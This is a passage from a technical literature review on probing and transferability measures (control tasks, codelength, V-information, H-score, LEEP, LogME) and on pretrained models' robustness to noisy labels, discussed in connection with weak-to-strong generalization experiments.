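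The less selective, nonlinear probe often mistakenly tagged words such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural names, while the linear probe usually tagged them correctly as singular. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the nonlinear probe had formed the plural-name category itself by combining separate clues for names and plurals.

Selectivity and accuracy can rank layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to words being easier to identify from the first layer. Most words are usually used as one part of speech, so a probe can predict part of speech well from that layer by recognizing the word.

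This explanation also implies a weakness in the method. If word identity is easy to read from a representation, control accuracy reflects the representation as well as the probe. For example, the prompt-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

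Researchers still use control tasks and can design them to test a particular rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would work when transplanted. Early states worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than this control by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A study of answer correctness could similarly shuffle labels among answers that share the same number of words with the question. The gap between the real and control probes would then measure how much the probe detects beyond word overlap.

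### The same information in every layer

The second objection is more basic. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information. This is the amount by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R and can do unlimited computation. A probe's average loss cannot fall below H(T | R), so a better probe always gives a closer estimate of it. On this view, there is no reason to prefer simple probes or to penalize a probe for memorizing, and learning a language also involves a good deal of memorizing.

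BERT almost certainly gives every sentence a different set of vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its vectors. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The same is true of any model that keeps its inputs distinct, including one with random weights, so mutual information cannot distinguish a model that represents a concept clearly from one that merely preserves the text.

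Pimentel and colleagues illustrated the problem by comparing BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits, and the best probe on fastText reduced it to 0.39. In Basque, however, more uncertainty remained with BERT (0.36 bits) than with fastText (0.29). BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about part of speech as fastText's, because a word's identity, and hence its fastText vector, can be recovered from its BERT vector. The probe had too little data to learn to extract all of this information from BERT. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that future work should define ease of extraction rigorously, which they did not attempt themselves.

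### Codelength, step by step

Voita and Titov (2020) offered such a definition in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the representations of a dataset. Only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the representations, she needs far fewer bits.

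In the online version of this code, Alice and Bob first agree on a type of probe, its starting weights and its training procedure. Alice divides the labels into blocks. She sends the first block without any prediction, at log₂K bits per label for K classes, or one bit if there are two. Both of them then train the same probe on that block and get identical weights. For the next block, a label to which the probe assigns probability p costs −log₂p bits. A label that the probe gave a 90% chance costs 0.15 bits, while one that it gave a 10% chance costs 3.3. Once Bob has the second block, they both retrain on everything sent so far, and Alice sends the third. The total is the codelength:

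L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations)

Here tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, and pᵢ is the probe trained on those tᵢ labels. The sum runs over every block after the first. In practice, a researcher doesn't need to transmit anything and just trains the probe on growing portions of the data, adding up its losses on the portion that follows each one.

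Suppose there are 1,000 binary labels, and two representations, A and B, of the same inputs.

| Block | Labels | A: bits per label | A: total | B: bits per label | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 4 | 600 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.2 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | | 330 | | 430 |

By the last block, the two probes have the same loss, but their codelengths differ by 100 bits because the probe on B needs more labels to learn the concept.

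Voita and Titov also split the total into two parts. At 0.2 bits per label, the final probe could encode all 1,000 labels in 200 bits. The remaining 130 bits for A and 230 for B come from learning the probe. This second part matters most when few labels are available.

### Random labels and random models

Voita and Titov applied the measure to Hewitt and Liang's task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. They included ELMo's layer 0, which represents each word without its context.

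| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Codelength: real tags | Codelength: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This is possible because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag can depend on the sentence. The codelengths for the two sets of tags still differed clearly, since memorizing a separate tag for each word takes a lot of data.

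Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. On the real task, whether layer 1 or layer 2 had higher accuracy depended on the random seed, but layer 1 always had the shorter code.

The second method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits to describe than they save in encoding the labels. On representations from layer 1, it reduced the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. The codelengths were close to those of the online method, so a small probe was also enough to express a concept that could be learned from few labels.

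The other test replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones. On a similar tagging task, accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code grew from 192 to 294 kbits. For labelling phrases, such as noun phrases and verb phrases, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 77.6% and the code grew from 570 to 1,081 kbits. Random layers were still much better than no layers, since tagging from layer 0 alone took 462 kbits. Evidently, even an untrained layer helps by mixing in information from neighbouring words. Showing that pretraining made a concept accessible therefore still requires a comparison with random weights, even when the codelength is low.

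Researchers later used codelength to predict which of two competing features a fine-tuned model would rely on. The codelength of a single concept measures its accessibility but not its prominence, because a rival concept might have a shorter code.

### Information that a limited predictor can use

Codelength avoids the paradox of mutual information by counting the cost of learning. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, avoided it in another way, by limiting the predictor. They fix a set V of allowed predictors, for example all linear probes. The predictive V-information from X to Y is the amount by which seeing X improves the best prediction in that set:

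I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach given X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest without X. V must include predictors that ignore their input, so that access to X never raises the lowest achievable loss. If V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information.

Processing can increase V-information, but never mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the original text for someone with unlimited computing power. A person or an ordinary language model can learn almost nothing from the message until someone decrypts it.

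A network's own layers can also raise V-information. For example, the input might be two random bits, coded as +1 or −1, and the label whether they differ. A linear probe on the two bits can do no better than guess. If one layer of the network multiplies the bits, the product is −1 exactly when they differ, so a linear probe on the product gets every label right. The linear V-information rises from zero to one bit, while the mutual information stays at one bit.

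V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for high-dimensional vectors. For simple sets of predictors, such as linear ones, the error in estimating V-information shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples.

The definition leaves the choice of V to the researcher, and the measured information depends on that choice. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) show that two representations can appear different when measured with a restricted predictor and identical when measured with a more flexible one. Linear probes are the natural choice for a student with frozen weights and a linear classifier on top. If all the student's weights are fine-tuned, it can do more than a linear probe, so linear V-information may understate what it can learn.

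### One curve, several measurements

V-information describes the best predictor that unlimited data could find, so it doesn't measure how many labels are needed to find that predictor. Whitney and colleagues showed that each of the various measures is a height, a width or an area on the same curve, which plots the probe's loss, rather than its accuracy, against the number of labels.

Two of the measures are their own and start from a target loss ε. The first, ε sample complexity, is the number of labels needed to reach it:

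εSC = min { n : L(n) ≤ ε }

L(n) is the expected loss of a probe trained on n labels. Surplus description length adds up the loss above ε along the way:

SDL = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

If Alice and Bob retrain only between blocks, for example, the curves for representations A and B are step functions. A's curve is at 1 bit up to 100 labels, 0.5 bits up to 200, 0.3 bits up to 400, and 0.2 bits after that. Assume that it stays at 0.2 bits however many labels are added, that the two classes are equally common, and that ε is 0.3 bits.

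| Measure | Where it is on the plot | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe loss with 100 labels | Height at 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Probe loss with 400 labels | Height at 400 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| V-information | Drop from 1 bit to the final height | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Codelength of 1,000 labels | Area under the curve up to 1,000 | 330 | 430 |
| ε sample complexity | First point at or below 0.3 | 200 | 400 |
| Surplus description length | Area between the curve and the line at 0.3 | 90 | 190 |

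Mutual information would also be the final height of a curve, but one for a probe that can take any form. Mutual information and V-information are the same for A and B, and so is the loss with 400 labels. A does better on the other measures, by margins that depend on the point on the curve.

Surplus description length is useful when the labels are partly unpredictable, as human preferences are. If people agree with the majority view only 70% of the time, each label takes at least 0.88 bits to encode on average, whatever the representation. Encoding 10,000 labels then takes at least 8,800 bits, and a 100-bit difference between two representations is only about 1% of that total. The surplus leaves out these unavoidable bits, provided that ε is set to at least 0.88 bits per label. With a lower ε, no probe can reach a loss of ε, and the surplus is infinite.

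### Rankings that depend on data and probe

Because loss curves can cross, codelength can also rank representations differently as the dataset grows. Whitney and colleagues found this on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo. With 461 labels, layer 0 had the shortest code, 12% shorter than layer 1's, but with about 475,000 labels, layer 1's code was 43% shorter than layer 0's. For a target loss of 0.1, the ε sample complexity was about 238,000 labels for layer 1 and about 475,000 for layer 2, while layer 0 never reached the target. With 461 labels, no layer reached it, so the measure gave a lower bound but no ranking.

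An artificial example from the same paper shows how such reversals arise. The label is the parity of certain bits in a string, meaning whether an odd number of them are 1. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, and the other is the raw string. If the copy is wrong 10% of the time, a probe on it reaches 90% accuracy almost immediately and never improves. With the raw string, one can solve for the relevant bits exactly, but only after seeing roughly as many examples as the string has bits. The better representation therefore changes from the copy to the string as the dataset grows.

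Which of the two is better depends on the target loss, so choosing a target requires the researcher to define "better". The noisy copy leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label. It is the better choice for a target of 0.5 bits, which it reaches with very few labels, but it can never reach a target of 0.1 bits.

The example also shows why the class of probe matters, because only a learner that can do the right kind of algebra can solve for the relevant bits. A linear probe on the raw string would stay near chance with any amount of data, so linear probes always do better on the noisy copy.

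In real language data, the best class of probe varies from one representation to another. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) therefore chose the best probe for each representation. They scored each pair of representation and probe by its Bayesian evidence, which is the probability it assigns to the correct labels, averaged over the probe's possible weights. This score favours the simplest probe that explains the data well, and is closely related to codelength.

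Across 28 tasks, pretrained representations always beat random ones on this score. For tasks on single words or pairs of words, the best probe usually had at least one hidden layer. FastText beat BERT on verb tense and on all the Turkish tasks on single words, perhaps because it builds word vectors from pieces of words and Turkish packs much of its grammar into word endings. A comparison limited to linear probes might have missed such results. Being linear also does not make a probe simple, since linear probes overfitted when Immer and colleagues did not penalize large weights enough.

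In weak-to-strong experiments, therefore, which student represents the concept more accessibly depends on the number of labels and the class of probe. Researchers comparing two models, or layers of one model, need to state both, and preferably choose them to resemble how the student will learn.

### Readable from random features

None of these measures fully resolves the concern from Alain and Bengio's work with a random network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) took this concern much further in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* If a network computes enough random nonlinear features of its input, a linear probe can read almost any smooth property from them. In a simulation with two hidden quantities, a random network about 100 units wide was enough for a linear probe to read both almost perfectly.

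Trained networks differed from random ones in how much of the representation the two quantities accounted for. Kutluozen and colleagues measured this by predicting the network's features from the quantities. In a network 1,024 units wide that they had trained to report the quantities, with a penalty on large weights, the quantities explained 99% of the variance in the features. They explained 78% without the penalty and about 20% in a random network. A probe that predicted the quantities from the features scored close to 100% in all three cases.

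Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3, a pretrained vision model, on computer-generated scenes with people and animals in known positions. A linear probe explained 88% of the variation in position. On the same architecture with random weights, it explained 33%, or 66% when better tuned. In the reverse direction, position explained 18% of the variance in the pretrained features and 2% in the random ones. Pretraining had clearly added structure, but most of the variance in the features came from something other than position. When they trained a probe on scenes in one drawing style and tested it on another, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65.

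The reverse score is similar to the share of variance, which word repetition dominated in the earlier two-coordinate example, so it is relevant to prominence. From the smallest DINOv3 model tested to the largest, the forward score rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while the reverse score fell from 0.26 to 0.17. If language models behave similarly, the target concept could be easier to read in a larger student but less prominent. However, Kutluozen and colleagues did not test language models, and the reverse score also has problems. On two standard image benchmarks, it was lower for the pretrained model than for the random one, partly because the random model's features varied in so few directions.

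### New combinations of concepts

A probe can also be accurate because of which concepts happen to occur together in its training data. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, studied this under superposition, where a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. Each concept adds its own direction to the vector, but the directions overlap, so a linear probe may be unable to read a concept even when it is linearly represented. With a million possible concepts of which 100 are active at once, they calculate that a nonlinear method could recover the active ones from about 920 dimensions, while a linear readout would need about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000.

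A probe can still score well if only some combinations of concepts occur. Suppose that in the training data, concepts 1 and 3 each appear only with concept 2. A probe for concept 1 can then rely partly on directions that reflect concept 2. This works on test data with the same pairings but fails when concepts 1 and 3 appear together.

In simulations with up to 500 concepts, linear probes reached 83% accuracy on new combinations of concepts. A method that first learned the concepts' directions from unlabelled data, then inferred which few were active in each input, reached 92%. It reached about 97% when given the true directions, so the vectors did contain the information needed to identify the active concepts. With thousands of concepts, the method no longer learned the directions well and was less accurate than the probes.

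There is much less evidence from real language models. On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma 2 2B, linear probes averaged 95.6% and the alternative 95.8%, but these tests used the same mix of concepts as the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues knew of no public benchmark that holds out known combinations in natural text, so it is still unknown whether probes on language models fail in this way.

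The question matters for weak-to-strong generalization because the cases a supervisor gets wrong may be unusual combinations. For the supervisor misled by word overlap, these are wrong answers that repeat words from the question and right answers that don't. A probe could reach 95% accuracy on a test set with few such answers and still misclassify most of them. Checking this would require leaving those combinations out of the probe's training data and scoring the probe on them separately.

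## Scores that predict fine-tuning from frozen features, from 2019

By 2019, anyone who wanted to train an image classifier could start from dozens of pretrained models, and the best starting point depended on the task. Fine-tuning all of them was the reliable way to find it, but it was slow. *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported that fine-tuning one image model on aircraft photographs, with a search over training settings, took 161,000 seconds, or almost two days. Extracting the frozen model's features for the same photographs took 37 seconds. Researchers therefore looked for a score, computed from frozen features and the task's labels, that would rank models in the same order as fine-tuning.

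These transferability scores measure accessibility and take little compute. Researchers judge them by whether they predict a model's performance after training, so their record is evidence on whether measured salience could predict a student's results. Almost all of that evidence comes from experiments with correct labels.

### H-score, LEEP and LogME

Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Transferability in Task Transfer Learning*, which they first presented in 2019, proposed the H-score:

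H(f) = tr( cov(f(X))⁻¹ cov(E[f(X) | Y]) )

Here f(X) is the feature vector for an input X, and E[f(X) | Y] is the average feature vector of class Y. The first covariance matrix describes how the features vary over all inputs, and the second describes how the class averages vary. The trace, tr, sums the diagonal of their product. With a single feature, the score is the share of the feature's variance that comes from differences between the class averages.

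Suppose the feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the classes are equally common. The variance between the classes is then 1. If the variance within each class is also 1, the total variance is 2 and the H-score is 1/2 = 0.5. If the variance within each class is 4, the total variance is 5 and the H-score is 1/5 = 0.2, because the classes overlap more.

The H-score ignores a feature's amplitude, which can determine what a student learns first. Multiplying a feature by ten scales both covariances by the same factor, so the score doesn't change. The H-score is also only loosely connected to ordinary training. *PACTran* (2022) points out that it is optimal for a least-squares objective, which few people use to train classifiers.

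Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, used the categories that a model already predicts. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from trucks, and the new task is to tell animals from vehicles. The first step is to run the new photographs through the network and record the probabilities it gives to "cat" and "truck". The second is to estimate P(y | z), the probability of each new label y given each old label z, from those outputs and the new labels. The third is to predict the new labels by combining the two, and to average the log probability of the correct answers:

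LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ log Σ_z P(yᵢ | z) θ(xᵢ)_z

θ(xᵢ)_z is the probability that the network gives to the old label z for photograph i. If the network gives "cat" 90% for every animal and "truck" 90% for every vehicle, and the two are equally common, each correct label gets a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. LEEP is then −0.20. If the network gives 50% to both old labels every time, LEEP is −0.69. The best possible score is zero.

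LogME goes back to the features. It considers a linear readout with weights w that predicts the labels y from the matrix of features F. The best-fitting weights could overfit, so LogME averages the probability of the labels over all possible weights:

LogME = (1/n) max over α, β of log ∫ p(y | F, w, β) p(w | α) dw

The number α sets how small the weights tend to be before any labels are seen, and β sets how closely the labels should follow the readout. For classification, You and colleagues convert each class into a column of zeros and ones and average the score over the columns. The integral is the same Bayesian evidence that Immer and colleagues used to compare probes, and *Learning to Select Pre-Trained Deep Representations with Bayesian Evidence Framework* (2015) had already used it to choose image networks. You and colleagues made it much faster to compute, and LogME took 50 seconds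 on the aircraft photographs.

### How well the scores rank models

Most tests compare the ranking of models by score with their ranking by fine-tuned accuracy, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.5 means the rankings agree on 75% of pairs. Many studies report a weighted tau, which gives more weight to pairs that include a top model.

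In the first tests, the scores correlated with performance after transfer. Bao and colleagues scored five layers of ResNet-50 on a task with 100 object classes, and found that the loss after transfer fell almost linearly as the H-score rose. Nguyen and colleagues made 200 tasks from random subsets of the same 100 classes, and LEEP's Pearson correlation with accuracy across these tasks was at least 0.94. Kaichao You and colleagues ranked ten image models on nine datasets, and LogME's weighted tau was 0.7 or 0.8 on most datasets and about 0.5 on the worst.

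Later studies showed that such results depend heavily on the set-up. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) compared five scores in 715,000 experiments. Each experiment had a pool of candidate models, a target dataset and a measure of agreement between scores and accuracies. The researchers changed one of these at a time and checked whether the ranking of the five scores stayed the same. On their scale, 1 means the ranking never changed and 0 means no agreement between rankings.

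| What changed | Choosing a source dataset | Choosing an architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Target dataset | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Measure of agreement | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Pool of models | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The best score also depended on the task and on how the candidate models differed. When the candidates were trained on different datasets and the task was to label each pixel of an image, LogME was best in 56% of the experiments. When the candidates were different architectures for classifying whole images, LogME was best in 17%. A variant of LEEP that replaces the model's original categories with clusters of features was best in 73% of those experiments, but in only 4% of the pixel-labelling ones. The number of experiments is less impressive than it sounds, because about 297,000 of them reused the same 17 models in different combinations.

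Agostinelli and colleagues also repeated the kind of test that had favoured LEEP, with one model and many tasks made from subsets of a dataset's classes. Tasks with more classes are harder, and ranking the tasks by number of classes alone gave an average weighted tau of 0.87, against 0.88 for LEEP. When every task had the same number of classes, LEEP's tau fell to 0.42.

Model size causes a similar problem. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, examined a common benchmark of eleven image networks, many of them larger and smaller versions of the same design. They used one fixed ranking, mostly from largest to smallest, for every dataset. Its average weighted tau was 0.91, compared with 0.57 for LogME and 0.55 for the H-score. When they removed the largest versions, every score they tested fell below 0.6 on four of the six datasets. Students in weak-to-strong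 experiments also often differ mainly in size, so a measure of salience should beat a ranking by size before anyone credits it with predicting gains.

The H-score has a further weakness when labels are scarce, because computing it requires inverting a covariance matrix. If there are fewer examples than features, the estimated matrix has no inverse, and with only slightly more examples the result is unreliable. *Newer is not always better* (2021) reports a case in which the estimated score was about 75 times its true value. A shrinkage estimate, which pulls the covariance matrix towards a simpler one, largely corrected this error and often made the H-score competitive with newer scores.

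This probably explains an odd result from Nguyen and colleagues. With 250 labelled images per task, the H-score's correlation with accuracy was 0.88 for a network that produces 64 features per image and 0.03 for one that produces 512. A language model produces thousands of features, so a plain H-score would need many thousands of labels. Even then, a ranking based on one sample might not be reliable. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026) notes that researchers often simulate a small dataset by drawing a single random subset of a larger one.

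### Language encoders and the effect of fine-tuning

Kaichao You and colleagues also tested LogME on eight language models and seven tasks. On three of the tasks, it ranked the models in exactly the order of their fine-tuned accuracies, which the researchers took from incomplete public results. In *How to Determine the Most Powerful Pre-trained Language Model without Brute Force*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later questioned whether conclusions from image models carry over to language.

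Bassignana, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2022) ran a more careful test in *Evidence > Intuition*, using seven encoders (models such as BERT that turn text into vectors) and ten tasks, including sentiment, inference and finding names. Some encoders had trained on tweets, scientific papers or clinical notes. LogME correlated positively with final performance in 30 of 32 set-ups. In 20 of the 32, the weighted tau was above 0.41, which corresponds to choosing the better of two models at least 71% of the time. Twelve language researchers who ranked the same models from their descriptions did worse, and their rankings correlated negatively with performance three times as often as LogME's.

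LEEP did badly in preliminary tests. It relies on the categories a model learned in an earlier classification task, which encoders don't have. Bassignana and colleagues also suspected that the large number of dimensions in the vectors distorted the score.

In experiments by Bassignana and colleagues, LogME predicted accuracy best when the encoder stayed frozen and only a small classifier on top was trained. With averaged word vectors as input, the Pearson correlation between LogME and accuracy was above 0.8 on eight of the ten tasks. Fine-tuning the whole encoder raised accuracy but generally lowered the correlations.

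Full fine-tuning changes the features that the score measured. In the earlier example of two random bits, where the label is whether they differ, both classes have the same average features, so the H-score is zero. Yet fine-tuning could make the label readable by changing a layer to multiply the bits. A model with no information about the label would get the same score.

In experiments by Bassignana and colleagues, one task marked the relevant words with special symbols that the encoders had never seen, so the features LogME scored were a poor guide to those the fine-tuned model would use. On another task, labelling grammatical relations, most fine-tuned encoders scored between 93 and 95, which left little difference to predict.

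Image models show the same weakness, though not always to the same degree. On small tasks, LEEP's correlation with accuracy for one network fell from 0.74 when the network was frozen to 0.40 when it was fully fine-tuned. For another network, it fell only from 0.80 to 0.76. When Nguyen and colleagues used LEEP, the H-score and another score to choose among nine networks, none of the scores was a good predictor of accuracy after full fine-tuning. Frozen scores should therefore work better for the version of the weak-to-strong experiment in which Burns and colleagues trained only linear probes than for the version in which they fine-tuned the whole student.

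### Choosing large language models

Studies of larger language models have mostly replaced frozen features with short training runs, which can detect some of these changes. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters on three tasks. Their method trains each model on a small part of the data, then on half of that part, then a quarter, and so on. It fits a straight line to the loss against the amount of data on log-log axes, discarding the smallest runs when they stop fitting the line, and extends the line to the full dataset.

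| Basis for the ranking | Mixed instructions | Translation | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.21 | 0.36 | −0.24 |
| Performance without fine-tuning | −0.11 | 0.07 | −0.49 |
| Performance after one small run | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Extrapolation from several small runs | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The figures are correlations with performance after training on all the data, averaged over small runs that used 1/512 to 1/8 of it. A single small run can mislead because learning curves cross. With about 10,000 examples, a 256-million-parameter model looked best among four candidates, but a 124-million-parameter model overtook it with all the data.

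Lin and colleagues explain the early part of the curve with a quantity that they call pre-learned data size, D_l:

L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

L is the loss after fine-tuning on D examples, E is the loss with unlimited data, B sets the scale, and β describes how quickly the model learns. A larger D_l means that pretraining substitutes for more task examples. D_l is similar to accessibility, except that it describes a model whose weights can all change.

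*Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model that differed in their training objectives and data, so size could not explain the results. For each pair, the researchers tried to predict which version would do better after fine-tuning on commonsense reasoning, answering questions with documents, or answering them from memory. When they chose the version that was better at predicting the next word, they were right only 33–38% of the time, worse than guessing. When they chose the version that was better at filling in missing spans of text, they were right 61–70% of the time.

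With a few worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on questions with documents identified the better version 70–77% of the time on all three tasks. Accuracy on questions answered from memory did so only 47% of the time, even for fine-tuning on that same task. A classifier that combined five indicators reached about 75%, but it had to be trained on other versions that the researchers had already fine-tuned, so it would be less useful to someone starting with an entirely new set of models.

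*LENSLLM* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the extrapolation approach by adding a term for how a network's outputs change during training. On summarization, its predictions correlated at up to 0.86 with the results of full fine-tuning. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combines a description of the dataset with measurements from a short trial run. Across more than 1,300 runs, this predicted results better than extrapolating from early training. All the runs used one model with seven billion parameters, so the experiment tested the choice of data and settings but not of model.

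No published work appears to test the H-score, LEEP or LogME on large generative models. Lin and colleagues ruled out such scores because most of them assume a fixed set of labels, while a model that writes text can give many acceptable answers. That objection does not apply to a student that only has to judge whether an answer is right. The scores are still used for images. In *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025), LogME's tau was about 0.83 on two sets of surgical video, while the best version of the H-score reached 0.16 and 0.35.

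### Scoring with weak labels

Even a perfect transferability score computed on correct labels would predict only the strong ceiling, not the student's gain over its weak supervisor, because that gain also depends on whether the student copies the supervisor's errors.

When only weak labels are available, the H-score can be high for the wrong features. In the earlier example, the weak labels matched the truth in 60% of cases and a rival concept, word repetition, in 90%. Suppose one student represents only the truth, another only the rival, and a third both. For a feature that takes two equally common values and matches balanced labels in a share p of cases, the H-score is (2p − 1)². If two such features are independent, their scores add.

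| Student represents | H-score, correct labels | H-score, weak labels | Accuracy after training on weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth only | 1 | 0.04 | 100% |
| Rival only | 0 | 0.64 | 50% |
| Both | 1 | 0.68 | 50% |

The only student that learns the task has the lowest weak-label score. With enough data, LogME would rank the students in the same order, because it also measures how well a linear readout fits the given labels. LEEP has the same problem because it estimates P(y | z) from those labels. A high score on weak labels may mean that the student represents the target well, or that it represents whatever misled the supervisor.

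Random errors are much less harmful. If a share q of balanced binary labels flip at random, the difference between the class averages is multiplied by 1 − 2q, and the H-score is multiplied by the square of that factor. With 15% of labels flipped, every model's score falls to 49% of its original value, so the ranking stays the same if there is enough data to estimate it.

No published study appears to have computed these scores on a weak model's labels and checked whether they predict the student's gain. The closest experiment is by Nguyen and colleagues, who randomly flipped 15% of the labels in small image tasks with five classes and 50 examples per class. LEEP's correlation with accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.61 when they trained only a new output layer, and from 0.76 to 0.35 when they fine-tuned the whole network. Even random errors can therefore make LEEP much less predictive when there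 are few labels. But the experiment used one pretrained network on many tasks, so it did not test whether LEEP could choose among students. Random flips also differ from the systematic errors of a weaker model.

Later work avoids the problem by measuring the overlap between the two models' representations, which requires no labels. Another option is to score the students on a small set of trusted labels. This would identify the student that represents only the rival concept, but the student that represents both concepts would still tie with the one that represents only the target concept. To separate those two, a score would have to account for the rival concept and the supervisor's errors as well as the target.

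## Why pretrained models resist wrong labels, from 2019

Whether a student copies its supervisor's errors is a version of an older question about what networks learn when some of their labels are wrong. A network that starts from random weights usually learns the correct pattern first, then memorizes the wrong labels if training continues. Starting in 2019, researchers found that pretrained networks are much better at learning the pattern without also learning the errors. Most of these researchers corrupted the labels at random, which is convenient but produces errors unlike those of a weak model.

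### Experiments with random errors

In 2018, researchers showed that image networks trained from scratch could match pretrained ones if they trained for long enough, which put the value of pretraining in doubt. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) replied in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that pretraining still helps when labels are wrong. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced between 0% and 100% of the labels with random ones. Averaged over this range, the test error was 28.7% for networks trained from scratch and 15.9% for networks pretrained on ImageNet, a larger set of labelled photographs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, pretraining reduced the error from 55.4% to 39.1%.

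When Hendrycks and colleagues removed the 153 ImageNet categories related to CIFAR-10, the average error was 14.5%, so the benefit did not come from having seen labels for the same objects. Some of the benefit may have come from shorter training. The pretrained networks made 10 passes over the data and the others made 100, and long training on wrong labels encourages memorization.

A network's representation can also separate the correct classes when its answers are wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, trained networks from random weights on noisy labels, then fitted linear probes to their representations using correct labels for 10% of the data. In one test on CIFAR-10, they swapped labels between similar categories, such as deer and horse, at a rate of 80%. A network trained with a method designed for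 noisy labels scored 56.2%, but the linear probe reached about 93%. Presumably the network's representation separated deer from horses but the network had learned the wrong names for them, and a few correct labels were enough to fix this. A student in the weak-to-strong experiment would stay wrong because it has no such labels.

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) provided the clearest evidence on language models in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT to find names of people, places and organisations in news text, after randomly changing up to half of the labels. Accuracy rose quickly, stayed level for several passes over the data while BERT still did not fit the wrong labels, then fell as BERT memorised them. During the level phase, changing 30% of the labels lowered validation performance by only 0.9%. A BERT with random starting weights had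 no such phase. Neither did a pretrained image network, so pretraining does not always produce one.

The wrong labels were easy to spot during this phase because BERT's loss on them was high. After four passes, a simple threshold on the loss identified them with an F1 score of 94% to 98%. But BERT also failed to learn correct labels that were rare. When Tänzer and colleagues removed most of the sentences that mention places, BERT needed about 25 such sentences before it labelled any places, and about 100 to label places well. A student may likewise miss part of a concept if that part appears in only a few of its labels.

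*Reason to Rote* (2025) found the same order of learning in arithmetic. Its models were trained on sums, some labelled with wrong answers. Before the models memorized the wrong answers, they gave the correct answer to almost 100% of the wrongly labelled sums.

### A classifier that fits only the strong directions

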